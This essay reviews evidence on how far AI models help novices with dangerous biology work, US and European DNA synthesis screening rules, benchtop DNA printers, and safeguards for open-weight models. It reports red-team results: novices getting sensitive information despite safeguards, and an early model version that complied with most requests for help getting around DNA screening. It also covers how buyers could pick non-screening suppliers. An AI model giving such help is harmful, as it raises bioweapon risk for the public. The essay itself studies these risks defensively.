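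For some time, AI models have answered written biology questions better than most experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current model scored about 61% on a virology test where experts average 21.6%.

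Novices can use this knowledge, at least on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written and programming tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Those who could use models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with models beat the experts. The models often did better alone, which suggests the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

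The best evidence on real laboratory work is less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a summer 2025 trial that randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups could use the internet. Over eight weeks, the novices worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

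Of the 77 people who could use AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who could not (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but it doesn't show that the models were useless. With only nine successes, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with models tended to get further before failing, and they did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group. Combining the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

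The setup also differed from what a real attacker would face. The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, so participants used something closer to a local model than to an ordinary ChatGPT account. They also provided an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial didn't test whether a novice could obtain them.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that flawed plans were another reason for the low success rates. Many people had taken those rates as a sign that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. One task began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original data suggested that 56 people with models got this part right, but only 12 went on to succeed. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that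 could have worked.

Among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%. That may overestimate how well everyone else would have done, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. But bad advice from the models seems to explain some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was already more worried in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. Writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying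 it out, so this result doesn't contradict the trial.

I think today's models probably help novices in the laboratory more than the 2025 trial found, but it would take a new trial to know how much more. The best open-weight models, which are less than a year behind the best closed ones, are probably also better than the models in that trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

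These studies all concern novices. The trial can't show how much good advice would help a trained biologist, who already has the hands-on skills that the novices lacked.

### How companies screen DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA online by submitting a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that this technology could be dangerous. By the mid-2000s private organizations had developed screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

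The software compares each order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, someone has to decide whether the order is legitimate. A vaccine researcher may need the same sequence as a terrorist, so the company has to check who the customer is. An established virology laboratory can explain such an order much more easily than an unknown customer with a new email address.

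Screening DNA orders is the closest equivalent to a bank's check on a payment. It happens before the harm, and it works the same way whether the buyer got advice from a hosted model, a local model or a textbook. Checking the customer also provides some of the context that a model lacks.

A DNA company that ships a dangerous order may never find out, whereas a bank learns about its mistakes when victims complain. Real attackers are also so rare that the company can't estimate its catch rate from past cases, so it has to rely on test orders. Such tests have found gaps in screening software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that retests of four updated tools showed developers had repaired some of these gaps.

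It is also hard to say how many companies screen. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds and promotes DNA screening, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The present share could be well below this target.

### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, screening is becoming compulsory for some purchases. Earlier rules required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The rules relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the rules with a stricter policy.

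NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the new system will work. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. A supplier must:

- run every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
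- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep its records for at least eight years

NIST will also send test orders to suppliers, which should produce better evidence than the suppliers' own assurances. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so it is too early to measure its results.

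The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't apply to buyers without federal funding, such as private companies and individuals. A lone attacker seems much more likely to be a private customer than a federal grantee. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article on the Chinese site ScienceNet, reports that MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes companies will extend screening to all their customers.

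A DNA supplier has less incentive to screen orders than a British bank has to stop fraud. The bank may have to refund the victim of a fraud it failed to stop. A DNA company that screens carefully pays for software and staff, annoys some honest customers and may lose them to a cheaper competitor. If a careless competitor ships something dangerous, the harm falls on everyone else. This may be why major American DNA companies have endorsed a screening law for the whole US market.

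AI companies also want mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June whose signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Bills in both chambers of Congress would address the lack of a mandate, but neither has passed. Until one does, a future president could revise the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding.

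Europe has done less. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that the European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, which the European Parliament and member governments must still approve. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. This would work best if the rules covered the whole American market.

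### DNA printers

A laboratory can also make DNA itself with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints short pieces from a digital sequence. The laboratory then no longer sends orders to a supplier that could screen them, so screening happens only if the manufacturer builds it into the machine.

The new US policy tries to do this by requiring new machines bought by federally funded laboratories to refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The earlier rules covered only the sale of such machines. Like WhatsApp's scam warnings, these checks run on the user's device. But WhatsApp users want the protection, so they have less reason to remove it than an attacker who owns a DNA printer.

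According to 王, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that the policy doesn't cover the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues think benchtop machines need to be secured and write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on this full-time.

Gronvall also warns that screening synthetic DNA doesn't block other ways of making a dangerous pathogen. Sentinel Bio has started a program on some of the other suppliers, including automated laboratories, contract research companies and sellers of live pathogens. Checks at several of these would make an attacker less likely to get everything they need unnoticed.

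### Why a good average reassures less than it does for spam

A high average catch rate is less reassuring when a single successful attack would be a disaster, and attackers here can improve their odds by choosing their supplier. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and each of those has a 90% chance of recognizing a particular dangerous order. (The first figure is roughly Sentinel Bio's goal for 2030, and I made up the second.) A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of being caught, about the same as British banks' catch rate for unauthorized fraud. But a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them and never be caught. Sentinel Bio therefore wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through.

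Even a buyer without inside knowledge can try again. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of five suppliers accepts the order is

1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 81%.

Reporting could change this a lot. If the first refusal led the police to the attacker, the attacker would escape only if the first supplier accepted the order, which has a 28% chance. Under the US policy, screeners will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, but suppliers that don't screen will have nothing to report.

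Buying the DNA is only one step, and AI can weaken the defenses that come after it. Suppose that 5% of the people who obtained the DNA could do the rest of the work. With screening that stops 72% of buyers, 1.4% of attempts would succeed. If better models raised the 5% to 25%, the success rate would rise to 7%, and screening would have to stop about 94% of buyers to return it to 1.4%. These numbers are illustrative, and the 5% is probably much too high for a real weapon. But judging DNA screening does require knowing how much models help in the laboratory.

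The earlier formula for banning advertisers also gives suppliers a good case for being strict, because the right threshold falls as the harm from a miss grows. If checking an order costs $200 and a missed attack would cost $10 billion, any order with more than a 1 in 50 million chance of leading to an attack is worth checking. A delayed order is annoying for a researcher, but a phone call or a few documents can usually resolve the problem.

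Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both would help against natural outbreaks too, and they are the only defenses mentioned here that still work after an attacker gets past every check.

### What developers of open models can do

The provider of a hosted model can keep adding safeguards. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with requests for help getting around DNA screening. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request. An early version with the outside classifiers switched off refused only 2%, but after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Developers who publish weights can't update the copies people have downloaded, so they have to do more to prevent misuse before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot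 did with material on cyberattacks. This suits biology better than fraud because most users never need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text.

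As with Moonshot's model, the main weakness is that a user can give the model the right documents or let it search the web. Filtering would therefore hinder novices, who don't know what to look for, more than experts. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out more from the biology that remains. Removing more of the biology would make this harder, but would also make the model less useful to medical researchers.

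Developers can also test how dangerous a model could become if malicious users modified it. OpenAI filtered some material on biological and chemical weapons from the training data for gpt-oss-120b, which it released in 2025. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at risky biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3. The researchers judged that releasing gpt-oss-120b would add little to what existing open models could do.

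This kind of test is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses, because an attacker can fine-tune the model too. But o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts, so a score below o3's isn't very reassuring. The comparison also covers only the fine-tuning methods available at the time.
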